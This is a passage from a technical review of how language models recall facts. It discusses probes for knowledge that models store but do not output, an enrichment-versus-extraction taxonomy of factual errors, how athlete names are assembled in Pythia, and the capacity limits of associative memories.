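| Toronto | No | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ottawa | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Montreal | No | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Vancouver | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The city of Ottawa | Yes | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six correct-wrong pairs. By probability, "Ottawa" ranks above "Montreal" and "Vancouver" but below "Toronto", and "The city of Ottawa" ranks below all three, so K = 2/6, or about 0.33. By probe score, both correct answers rank above all three wrong ones, so K = 6/6 and K* = 1. If the probe had given "Toronto" 0.40, "Toronto" would have ranked above "The city of Ottawa", so K would be 5/6 and K* would be 0. The probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so it would reject them all if used as a yes-or-no classifier, but K depends only on their order.

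"The city of Ottawa" has a low probability partly because people rarely phrase the answer that way, and the rarity of a phrasing is weak evidence of what the model stores. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used two other external scores alongside the plain probability. One adjusts the probability for the answer's length. The other, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the "correct" option when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct.

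One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. With two correct and four wrong candidates, K was 3/8 by probability and 5/8 by P(True). P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, though it scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 and 0.065).

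### Correct answers that never appear

The study covers three open models trained to follow instructions, the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The team chose these relations because each question has one clear answer, and there are too many candidates for guessing to work well.

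For every question, the team collected the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token, plus 1,000 randomly sampled answers. A larger model from another family graded the answers. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the exact answer from the questions' source database, so the team added it.

The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the team paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one obtained by sampling more randomly. They avoided questions the model couldn't answer because a probe trained on those could learn to recognize unfamiliar questions rather than wrong answers. They also removed test questions from the training data and, for relations such as marriage, checked that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question.

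In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher average K than any of the three external scores. Its average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score and did especially well for Llama, so much of what Llama failed to produce could be obtained by asking it to check an answer.

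In 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer, added from the database, above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. A researcher who relied only on repeated questioning would have counted these facts as missing.

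The probe is much less impressive at picking answers from the samples. Always taking the most probable token answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and choosing the probe's top-ranked sample answered 23.7%. Adding the database answer where the samples lacked it raised this to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer. The original samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so the probe ranked a wrong answer first in nearly half of those. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were lucky guesses, in which case the model had no stored fact for the probe to detect.

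### Where the signal sits and how far it transfers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which came before *Inside-Out*, mapped where signals of correctness appear. The researchers let versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer freely, then trained a separate probe for each layer and token position. They measured the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

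The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began writing, and peaked at what the team calls the exact answer tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that means "Hartford". The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the network, roughly where attribute extraction takes place. (*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also marks exact tokens in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".)

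On TriviaQA, a probe at the last exact answer token scored 0.85 for the instruction-trained Mistral, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the whole response. Earlier studies often used the last token of the response, so they probably underestimated the signal. The best measure based on the output, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, scored 0.75. For Llama the probe's lead was smaller, 0.83 to 0.79.

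AUC resembles K but compares answers across different questions. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. Its AUC could be high because the model gets more of the easy questions right, but its K would be zero because all answers to the same question tie. Only K, or a similar comparison within one question, shows that a probe can tell Ottawa from Toronto.

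Orgad and colleagues ran one such comparison. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when the model was already mostly right. The largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, came when correct and wrong answers were about equally common, or when one wrong answer dominated and the correct one appeared only occasionally. In the latter case, choosing the most frequent answer always fails because the case is defined by a wrong answer being the most frequent. This exaggerates the probe's advantage over that method, although the probe still had to pick out the correct answer from the others.

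The signal transferred poorly to other tasks. The team trained probes on each of ten datasets, which included mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the team reported the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, which can't be below 0.5. The probes rarely did better than a method that used only the output logits.

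Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as answering the factual questions in TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a dataset about film roles. A probe for factual recall may therefore be useful beyond its own training set, but the results don't support a single internal marker of truth that works for every task.

### Reading the question instead of the answer

Orgad and colleagues' probe reached 0.76 for Mistral at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so it could only have been predicting whether the model would succeed. Some questions are easier than others, and another system may be able to identify the easier ones just as well.

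In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own vectors predict its correctness better than another model's vectors do. For example, to predict whether Llama will answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's vectors (the self-probe) and another on Gemma's vectors for the same question (the external probe). If the self-probe does no better than the external probe, access to the answering model adds nothing that a different model couldn't supply. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

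On the full factual datasets, external probes matched self-probes for two of the three models. But the models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time. A signal in Gemma's vectors that predicts Gemma's success therefore also predicts Llama's, and this overlap could hide a signal that only Llama has.

To separate the two, the team used the same probes but looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On these questions, the self-probes beat the external ones in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no such lead in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth, as expected if it came from each model's own retrieval of facts.

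The advantage is small. With a 32-billion-weight model added to the possible external probes, it was 0.03 to 0.08 AUC at the best layers. The published differences imply that the self-probes reached only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 on all of TriviaQA. The comparison is also biased against external probes, because any sign of Gemma's own success in its vectors predicts the wrong result for the other model whenever the two disagree. The gap therefore shows that model-specific information exists, but doesn't reliably measure how much.

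For factual questions, a probe can detect something about the particular model, but most of its success at this task comes from features that other models can also detect. Much of the predictive power remained when the team reduced the questions to names and nouns, which suggests that familiarity with the subject matters a great deal. These predictions do not identify the correct answer. A model's vectors could show that a lookup will fail precisely because the model has not stored the fact.

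In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked where such a confidence signal comes from. They trained probes on eight models of 2 to 13 billion weights to predict what share of 32 sampled answers would be correct, using the last layer's vector at the end of the question. Then they used causal tracing on questions made from CounterFact and compared how much of the answer's probability and of the probe's confidence each restored vector recovered.

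Confidence and probability usually recovered together. In most cases, a proportional rule explained more than 60% of the variation, with half the lost confidence returning when half the lost probability did. Removing single attention or MLP layers gave a looser match, with a median of 33%, though it beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The team concludes that confidence on recall questions comes largely from the same parts of the network as the answer, rather than from a separate checking process.

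Some of that overlap arises because the probe reads the last layer just before the model begins its answer, so most damage to the answer will also reach the probe. Still, the two signals can move in opposite directions. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the vector at "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google".

Confident wrong answers are a harder problem. One of the models gave a wrong answer with high confidence when asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may be following the path that leads to the wrong answer. They left these cases out of the tracing analysis because tracing needs the correct answer to have some probability that can be restored. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model retrieves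 the wrong knowledge, its internal states resemble those behind correct answers.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A confidence probe therefore seems best at detecting uncertainty, which makes it a poor guide to recall failures in which a strong wrong association displaces a stored fact. Ranking the answers to one question matters most in those cases.

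### Correcting a biased threshold

A model's yes-or-no answer can be worse than its own output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its internal vectors separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

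This looks like striking evidence of hidden knowledge, but most of the information was also in the output. When the model has to choose between the two words, its decision depends on the margin

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

and it answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. The margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. However, all of them were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The model's output ranked the conclusions fairly well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place.

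The team fitted a threshold of about 2.93 and counted an answer as "YES" only if the margin m exceeded it. They fitted the threshold on 29 logical structures, tested it on a thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by moving the average margin back to zero. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01 AUC.

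Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiment can't establish this for facts, because the premises are in the prompt and the model has to judge a conclusion rather than recall anything from training. Part of the signal also came from the plausibility of the conclusion, since a probe reached 0.817 without the premises.

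A single misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out* either, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same number from every margin leaves that order unchanged. P(True) rises and falls with this kind of margin because Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the two answer options alone. Their comparison therefore already removed any disadvantage the output had from a poor threshold, and the probe still scored higher.

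A bias that differs between answers could change their ranking. For example, if a model favors "BMW" in any question about vehicles, whatever the subject, BMW could rank above Volvo even if the output contains usable information about the right company. A probe trained on labeled answers might learn to discount this bias, whereas the external scores were calculated without training data that could be used to correct it. The model would then still store the fact, but correcting its output scores might be enough to reveal it.

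For facts, threshold bias is a bigger concern in yes-or-no recognition tests, such as those by Davidson and colleagues. A model that accepts every proposed answer appears to lack the fact, even if its margin for "yes" over "no" is consistently higher when the answer is true. Testers with access to the output probabilities can check these margins before concluding that the fact is missing.

### Controls for a claim of hidden knowledge

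To show that a model stores a particular answer, a test has to compare answers to the same question. Probes that predict success from the question alone, like those of Ashuach and colleagues and Teplica and colleagues, can't show this. *Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question and keeps its training and test questions separate, so it is better evidence than a high AUC on a mixed set of questions.

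The study's comparison with the output is less complete. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but the study tests only three, none of them trained. A fairer comparison would use a small classifier trained only on output scores, with the same labeled examples as the probe. Testers could also subtract the score that each answer gets when the subject is missing from the question, to remove a general bias toward names like BMW. If the probe no longer did better after these changes, the fact would still be in the model, but testers could recover it without access to the internal states.

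The probe ranked a never-sampled answer first in 9% of questions, but this result needs another check because the probe could have learned to prefer clean, well-formed names. Its correct training examples were the answers the model gave when it always took the most probable token, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. A name from a database is also likely to be clean and well formed. Villuri and colleagues found that appearance can strongly predict correctness when models write out conclusions themselves. For their 4-billion-weight model, ten visible features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Short names offer fewer such clues, but they still offer some.

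A direct test would add to each set of candidates a wrong name from the same database that matches the right one in format, nationality and period. A question about a nineteenth-century French novel would get another French novelist of the time. If the probe ranked the wrong name first nearly as often as the right one, the 9% would mostly reflect how the answer looks. The case for stored facts would be much stronger if the probe almost never ranked the wrong name first. Gekhman and colleagues report no such test.

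*Inside-Out* also tested only three models, of 7 to 9 billion weights, because sampling and grading so many answers takes a lot of computation. The results differ too much between these models to assume that their average holds for frontier systems. Finally, the model may not use the information that the probe reads. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the vector and check whether the answer changes too, as in repairs that steer a model's internal states.

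## Sorting wrong answers by the stage that failed

Questions and probes can suggest that a model stores a fact, but they don't show which stage of recall failed when the model answers wrongly. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to sort tens of thousands of errors by which of two steps failed. In an enrichment error, the layers that process the subject never load the correct attribute. In an extraction error, those layers load it, but the attention heads at the end of the prompt fail to pick it out.

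### From a prompt to a label

The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of factual statements with the last word missing, which has several hand-written wordings for each relation. Yu and colleagues kept only relations that give each subject one answer, such as a person's native language, a company's headquarters or a product's manufacturer. This left about 80,000 prompts, which they ran on Llama-2 7B (the chat version), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

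They took the model's most probable token beginning with a capital letter as its answer and marked it correct if it matched the start of the true attribute. They dropped any prompt for which none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalized, so each model ended up with a different set of prompts.

They then labeled each wrong answer in four steps:

1. Save the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token.
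2. Apply the logit lens to each output, which gives one ranking of the whole vocabulary per layer.
3. Find the correct attribute in every ranking and keep its best rank.
4. If the best rank is outside the top 1% of the vocabulary, call the answer an enrichment error. Otherwise, call it an extraction error.

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its cut-off is rank 320. For Pythia and GPT-J it is 502.

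Suppose Llama-2 completes "The capital city of Canada is" with "Toronto", and that "Ottawa" is a single token with these invented ranks at the token "Canada":

| Layer | 4 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Ottawa" | 14,200 | 2,900 | 610 | 240 | 1,750 |

If no other layer gives a better rank than the 240 at layer 18, this is an extraction error, because 240 is within the top 320. If the rank at layer 18 were 350 instead, the same wrong answer would be an enrichment error.

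Neither the rank of "Toronto" nor what the attention heads do affects the label. An extraction error is therefore any wrong answer for which the correct word passed the cut-off, including cases where the heads retrieved "Ottawa" and a later layer overrode it.

### Why GPT-J looks different

The three models' errors divided as follows:

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
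| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment errors, share of wrong answers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of wrong answers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it has less general world knowledge than newer models. The comparison with Pythia makes this doubtful, because GPT-J answers a slightly larger share of its prompts correctly than Pythia does, and EleutherAI trained both models on the same public text dataset, the Pile.

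If the labels are right, GPT-J fails to load the attribute and answers wrongly in 49% of its prompts, compared with 23% for Pythia. GPT-J would have to be much better at extraction to reach the same accuracy. If the attribute passed the cut-off in every correct answer, GPT-J would answer correctly in 53% of the prompts where it loads the attribute, and Pythia in only 32%. That is possible, but the two models would then differ in how they recall facts as much as in how many they know.

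The logit lens may also work less well on GPT-J's MLP layers. Belrose and colleagues describe its failure on GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Geva and colleagues showed that the lens works on GPT-J's attention outputs at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the attribute. At the subject's last token, however, the model is predicting whatever word follows the name.

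The different prompt sets could matter too. The filter left GPT-J with about 9,000 fewer prompts than Pythia, and Yu and colleagues don't report the shares for the prompts that the filter kept for all three models.

### Patching the suspected layers

To check the labels without relying on the logit lens, Yu and colleagues used patching. They measured how strongly a model favors its wrong answer as

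y = log(p(wrong answer) / p(correct answer))

which is positive whenever the wrong answer is more probable. They then adapted causal tracing to wrong answers, keeping only noise that lowered y. If restoring an MLP or attention output from the original run raises y again, that output contributes to the error.

For enrichment errors, the outputs that had the largest effects when patched came mostly from lower MLP layers at the subject's last token, while for extraction errors they came mostly from upper attention layers at the last position of the prompt. Labels based on what the MLP layers load at the subject therefore predicted where patching would have the most effect. This is the best evidence for the sorting, because the patching doesn't involve the 1% cut-off.

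The experiment doesn't quite show that fixing those outputs would fix the answers, though. Yu and colleagues describe the noisy run as truthful, but their appendix reports that the noise lowered y from 11.7 to only 2.3 on average. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable as the correct one. (An earlier version of the paper gives the same averages for a different set of models, so the figures may describe that experiment.)

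Noise can't supply a fact that the model lacks, but it can obscure which company a prompt is about, leaving the model little basis for favoring one city over another. The patching therefore identifies outputs that favor the wrong answer, rather than places where the right one was lost. In enrichment errors, the lower MLP layers may be loading misleading attributes as well as failing to load the correct one.

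No single layer accounts for most of a typical error. On the published heat maps, the average effect of any single output stays below 2, while the noise lowers y by 9.4.

That earlier version, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), used patching for the sorting itself. An error was "early-site" if outputs at the subject's first token in the lower half of the network had a larger average effect than outputs at the last position in the upper half, and "late-site" otherwise. Of 6,097 Llama-2 errors, 31.9% were early-site and 68.1% late-site, fairly close to the later version's 22.1% and 77.9%.

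The two methods give similar totals but may label individual errors differently, and neither version compares the labels prompt by prompt. The earlier paper traced late-site errors to upper MLP layers as well as attention heads, so "extraction error" may be too narrow a name for the larger group.

### Outward signs

If the two kinds of error are really different, they should also differ in ways that don't depend on the cut-off. Yu and colleagues compared three such features, averaged over the three models:

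| | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association of the subject with the correct attribute | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Association strength is the inner product of the input embeddings of the subject and an answer, which measures how closely they are linked before any layer has processed them. The clearer contrast between the two error types is that subjects of extraction errors have stronger links to both the correct and the wrong answer than subjects of enrichment errors do. Yu and colleagues stress that in extraction errors the wrong answer has a much stronger link to the subject than the correct one. That gap is larger than in enrichment errors in absolute terms (0.52 against 0.34) but smaller in relative terms, since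 the wrong answer's score is 44% higher than the correct one's in extraction errors and 72% higher in enrichment errors.

Robustness is the share of noise samples that do not make the model prefer the correct answer. More than half of the samples reversed an extraction error, while only 14% reversed an enrichment error. Yu and colleagues argue that in extraction errors the model has already retrieved the correct attribute and only needs to choose it. But when noise makes the subject unclear, the model can also favor a correct answer such as "France" just because it is common, so a reversal doesn't prove that the model had retrieved the fact.

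Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means less certainty. According to the published text, models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the published table shows the opposite. The sentence was probably left over from the earlier version, where the figures for Llama-2 were 4.39 for early-site errors and 4.17 for late-site errors. The difference is small in both versions and changes direction between them, so entropy doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of error.

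The entropies are high for both kinds. Even if they are measured in bits, they correspond to an even choice among more than 20 tokens, so many of the "answers" may just be the most likely capitalized word in a very uncertain prediction.

Yu and colleagues also observe that the wrong answer in an enrichment error is often nonsensical. For the band Mountain City Four, the model completes "was formed in" with "December" when the expected answer is a country. But a date also fits that wording. If the most probable token was part of a year, the scoring would have skipped it and taken a capitalized word instead, such as a month. The same may have happened with the Ukrainian magazine that the prompt calls "Korrespodent", where the model completed "formed in" with "April".

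In the paper's main example of an extraction error, the model completes "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", but the dataset gives "Germany" as the correct answer. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. A few examples can't show how common such cases are, but checking a random sample of each kind of error by hand would.

### How much depends on the cut-off

Yu and colleagues justify the 1% cut-off by showing that the correct attribute passes it in the vast majority of correct answers. This is a sensible starting point, but they don't report the shares for other cut-offs. Loosening the cut-off can only turn enrichment errors into extraction errors, and tightening it can only do the reverse. If many attributes have a best rank near 320, a small change in the cut-off could alter the shares considerably.

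The attribute also has a separate chance to pass in every layer. A randomly ranked word has a 1% chance of passing in any one layer, so if the layers were independent, it would pass in at least one of 32 with probability 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. Real layers aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is high enough to matter when 78% of Llama-2's errors pass. The logit lens is also biased toward some words whatever the input. Belrose and colleagues found a large bias in GPT-Neo, where the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers.

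A baseline would help with both problems. For the wrong answer about Canada, testers could check how often "Canberra" or "Lima" reaches the top 320 at the same token. If other capitals pass nearly as often as "Ottawa", then passing is little evidence that the model retrieved something specific to Canada. The published comparison includes correct and wrong answers but no unrelated attributes.

The rule may give some errors the enrichment label even though the model did load the attribute. It applies to each MLP output separately, but Meng and colleagues found that the contributions of several layers add up. "Ottawa" could rank 900th in each of ten layers and still rank near the top of their sum. *Dissecting Recall* showed that attention heads can also supply the link between subject and attribute from their own weights. When they do, the attribute need not appear at the subject.

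The lens can also miss information. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information a model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the logit lens's top words hard to trust in early layers, where enrichment begins. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the tuned lens for future work. But the tuned lens is trained to translate the whole residual stream, not the output of one MLP layer, and to predict the next token. After "Canada", that token may be "is", so the tuned lens could hide the attributes the test is meant to find.

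### A rule based on the subject's influence

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by how much the wrong answer depends on the subject. They ran 12,293 prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, blocked attention from the subject's tokens, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. They called an error "associated" if the probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. In their example of an associated error, the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city to which Obama has strong links.

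Only 1,406 of Llama-3's 8,787 errors (16%) and 1,284 of Mistral's 8,939 (14%) were associated. The subject had less influence on the answer in the remaining, unassociated errors. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3, their subject vectors were also about 5% shorter than those for correct answers, which suggests weaker enrichment.

The two studies used different models, prompts and cut-offs, so associated errors may not correspond to extraction errors as one might expect. Extraction errors were the large majority for Llama-2 and Pythia. Cheang and colleagues set a demanding cut-off, the average for correct answers, and many correct answers will themselves fall below it. The cut-off in the logit-lens study is lenient, because the correct word needs to reach the top 1% only once.

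The two rules also measure different things. If a model loads "Chicago" strongly for Obama but never loads "Honolulu", the answer "Chicago" is both an associated error and an enrichment error. Neither set of shares can therefore be used to estimate how often each stage fails in general.

### Failing stage and storage status

An enrichment error may not mean that the model lacks the fact, and an extraction error may not mean that it stores the fact. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless attributes enrichment errors to gaps in the model's knowledge of the subject, and Yu and colleagues describe them as insufficient knowledge in the lower MLP layers.

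But the label describes what happened in a single run, while storage concerns what the weights could produce under some other prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction from the outside, separating errors that an equivalent wording corrects from errors that recur under every wording. It counts knowledge as accessible if any tested condition produces the correct answer. Combining the failing stage with the storage status gives four cases:

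| | Enrichment fails | Extraction fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The model stores the fact** | The subject, as it appears in this prompt, doesn't activate the stored fact. A different spelling or an earlier passage might. | The model loads the attribute, but the heads carry too little of it to the last position or carry a different one. |
| **The model doesn't store the fact** | The layers have no such attribute to load. | The correct word is among the loaded words through a loose association, but nothing links it to the relation in question. |

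The magazine *Korrespondent* could belong in the top left cell, because the prompt leaves an "n" out of its name. A model might store the magazine's country but fail to load it if the misspelled name splits into different tokens and no longer matches the right keys in the MLP layers. That would be a recall failure at the enrichment stage.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) gives an example for the top right cell. In the multilingual model it examines, attention in layer 15 extracts the correct attribute for English prompts but does so too weakly for prompts in other languages. The English answer shows that the model stores the fact.

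The bottom right cell includes lucky cues from names. A company's Swedish-sounding name might bring "Sweden" into the top 320 even if the model never learned where the company came from. The logit-lens rule would count a wrong answer as an extraction error, but even with better extraction the model would only be guessing from the name.

ParaRel's multiple wordings can help test some of these labels. Later words can't affect what the model computes at the subject's tokens, so "Asprey's headquarters are in" and "Asprey is based in" produce identical MLP outputs at the last token of "Asprey", and "London" has the same best rank in both.

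Llama-2 completed the first of these prompts with "New", which Yu and colleagues list as an enrichment error. If it completed the second with "London", and not by a lucky guess, the model would store the fact, and its computation at "Asprey" would be enough to recall it. The error would then have arisen later in the first prompt, even though "London" ranked outside the top 1%. The team could count such pairs in the answers it had already collected, which would give a minimum number of errors wrongly labeled as enrichment errors.

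## Weak enrichment of the subject

If "London" really is missing from what Llama-2 computes at "Asprey", calling the mistake an enrichment error still leaves its cause open. The model may have failed to combine the pieces of the name, so later layers looked up the wrong thing. Training may never have stored the fact, perhaps because the weights had no room for it. Or later training may have damaged a fact that an earlier version could recall. The remedy might be a corrected spelling, more training or a return to older weights, depending on the cause.

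The usual signs of weak enrichment don't show which of these causes is responsible. For instance, Cheang and colleagues found shorter subject vectors in unassociated errors, which would be consistent with any of them.

### Joining the pieces of a name

Many names are longer than one token. In an example from Geva and colleagues, the sprinter Pietro Mennea's name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him on its own. In GPT-2 XL, on average only 19.3% of the top 50 words for even the most informative token embedding in a name are related to the subject, compared with nearly 50% for the finished subject vector. Attention has to combine information from the tokens before the MLP layers can retrieve information about the person.

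*Fact Finding* (2023), by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, traces this step in Pythia 2.8B. The team used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave Tiger Woods and golf as an example, then named one athlete whose sport the model had to supply.

The joining happens in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1. Attention heads there copy information about the earlier tokens of the name to its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum:

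vector after layer 1 ≈ F(first name) + L(last name) + constant

F and L work like two lookup tables, each with one vector per vocabulary token. They write to different parts of the vector, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname.

The sum of the two name vectors records both names but nothing about the person they identify together. Suppose that Adam Reed and Brian Stone play basketball, while Adam Stone and Brian Reed play baseball. A linear classifier on the sum gives each name a fixed number of points for basketball and adds them up. The two basketball players together get the same total as the two baseball players, because both pairs contain the same four names. One pair's total can't be positive while the other's is negative, so no choice of points classifies all four people correctly. To respond to a particular combination of names, the model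 needs the non-linear functions in its MLP layers.

In Pythia, MLP layers 2 to 6 do most of the subject enrichment. To see when the sport becomes readable, the team built a classifier from the weights of a layer-16 attention head that carries the sport to the end of the prompt. The classifier identified the sport for about 90% of the athletes by layer 6 and 98% at layer 16. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time.

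Removing the attention outputs of layer 0 or layer 1 ruined the lookup, but removing them from layer 2 onwards did little harm. With those later outputs replaced by averages and all the text before the name deleted, the classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6 and up to 94% in later layers. The lookup therefore depends mainly on the name itself and on how the first two layers join its tokens.

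If the early layers fail to join the first name and surname, the vector after layer 1 might contain "Duncan" but too little of "Tim". The MLP layers would then add attributes that fit the surname, or those of a better-known Duncan. A misspelling could cause a similar failure by changing the name's tokens so that their sum matches no stored person.

Ambiguous names cause a different problem. If two people share a full name, the model can combine the name's tokens correctly and still produce the same representation for both people. The lookup would then have to blend their attributes or favor one person's, unless earlier words in the prompt help distinguish them.

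The athlete experiments don't show how often weak enrichment causes recall to fail, because the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of these correct answers could still be lucky guesses. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 unknown athletes, it would be right about 333 times. The team set the probability threshold to exclude most such guesses.

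The study also shows how a test could find weak enrichment where there is none. For some athletes, the layer-16 head attended to an earlier token of the name. The team suspects that the first four tokens of a five-token name sometimes already identify the person, so the lookup happens there. A test of the last token would then miss it, as with "Windows Media Player".

### How much the weights can hold

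Even with a well-joined name, the MLP layers can only return what training stored. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many facts a simplified memory can hold. The simplest version is a single matrix W with d rows and d columns. Each subject x has a random input vector e(x) of length 1, and each answer y has a random output vector u(y) of length 1. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

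W = u(y₁) e(x₁)ᵀ + u(y₂) e(x₂)ᵀ + u(y₃) e(x₃)ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by e(x₁) gives u(y₁) plus some of every other answer's vector, in proportion to the overlap between that answer's subject vector and e(x₁). The memory then returns the answer whose output vector best matches the result.

Overlaps between input vectors can make the memory pick the wrong output. Suppose company A is based in Paris, and companies B and C are based in London. The input vectors of B and C each have an inner product of 0.6 with that of A, and the output vectors of the two cities don't overlap. Given A's input vector, the memory gives Paris a score of 1 and London a score of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. It returns "London", although the term for A and Paris is in the matrix at full strength. In a crowded memory, whether a fact counts as stored can therefore depend on the question used to test for it.

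Random vectors with many dimensions overlap only slightly, but the overlaps add up. If N facts all have different answers and N is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the scores of wrong answers spread around zero with a standard deviation of roughly √N/d, while the correct answer scores about 1.

For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. With 10,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the highest wrong score is typically about 0.4, so the correct answer easily scores highest. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the highest wrong score is about 1.4, so the memory usually returns a wrong answer.

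Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts such a matrix can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, d², up to logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives their condition for N facts as d² ≫ N(log N)⁴. For 10,000 facts, (log N)⁴ is about 7,200, so the theorem is more useful for estimating how capacity grows than for setting an exact limit. When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices, d² had to grow only in proportion to N log N for at least 99% of answers to be correct. An MLP layer follows a similar rule, with its width times d in place of d².

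One-layer transformers trained on 1,024 facts, formed from 32 subjects and 32 relations, could reach nearly 100% accuracy with fewer MLP weights if they had more attention weights, or with fewer attention weights if they had more MLP weights. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 XL that attention heads store some facts too.

They also show that storing N facts, each with M equally likely answers, takes at least N log₂ M bits, however the weights store them. With 1,024 possible answers, a fact takes 10 bits, so a memory of 6,000 bits can hold only about 600 out of 1,000 facts. Its average error is smallest when it keeps the 600 that come up most often. A full memory should therefore lose rare facts first, but a model with plenty of room could also lack rare facts because they appeared too few times in its training data.

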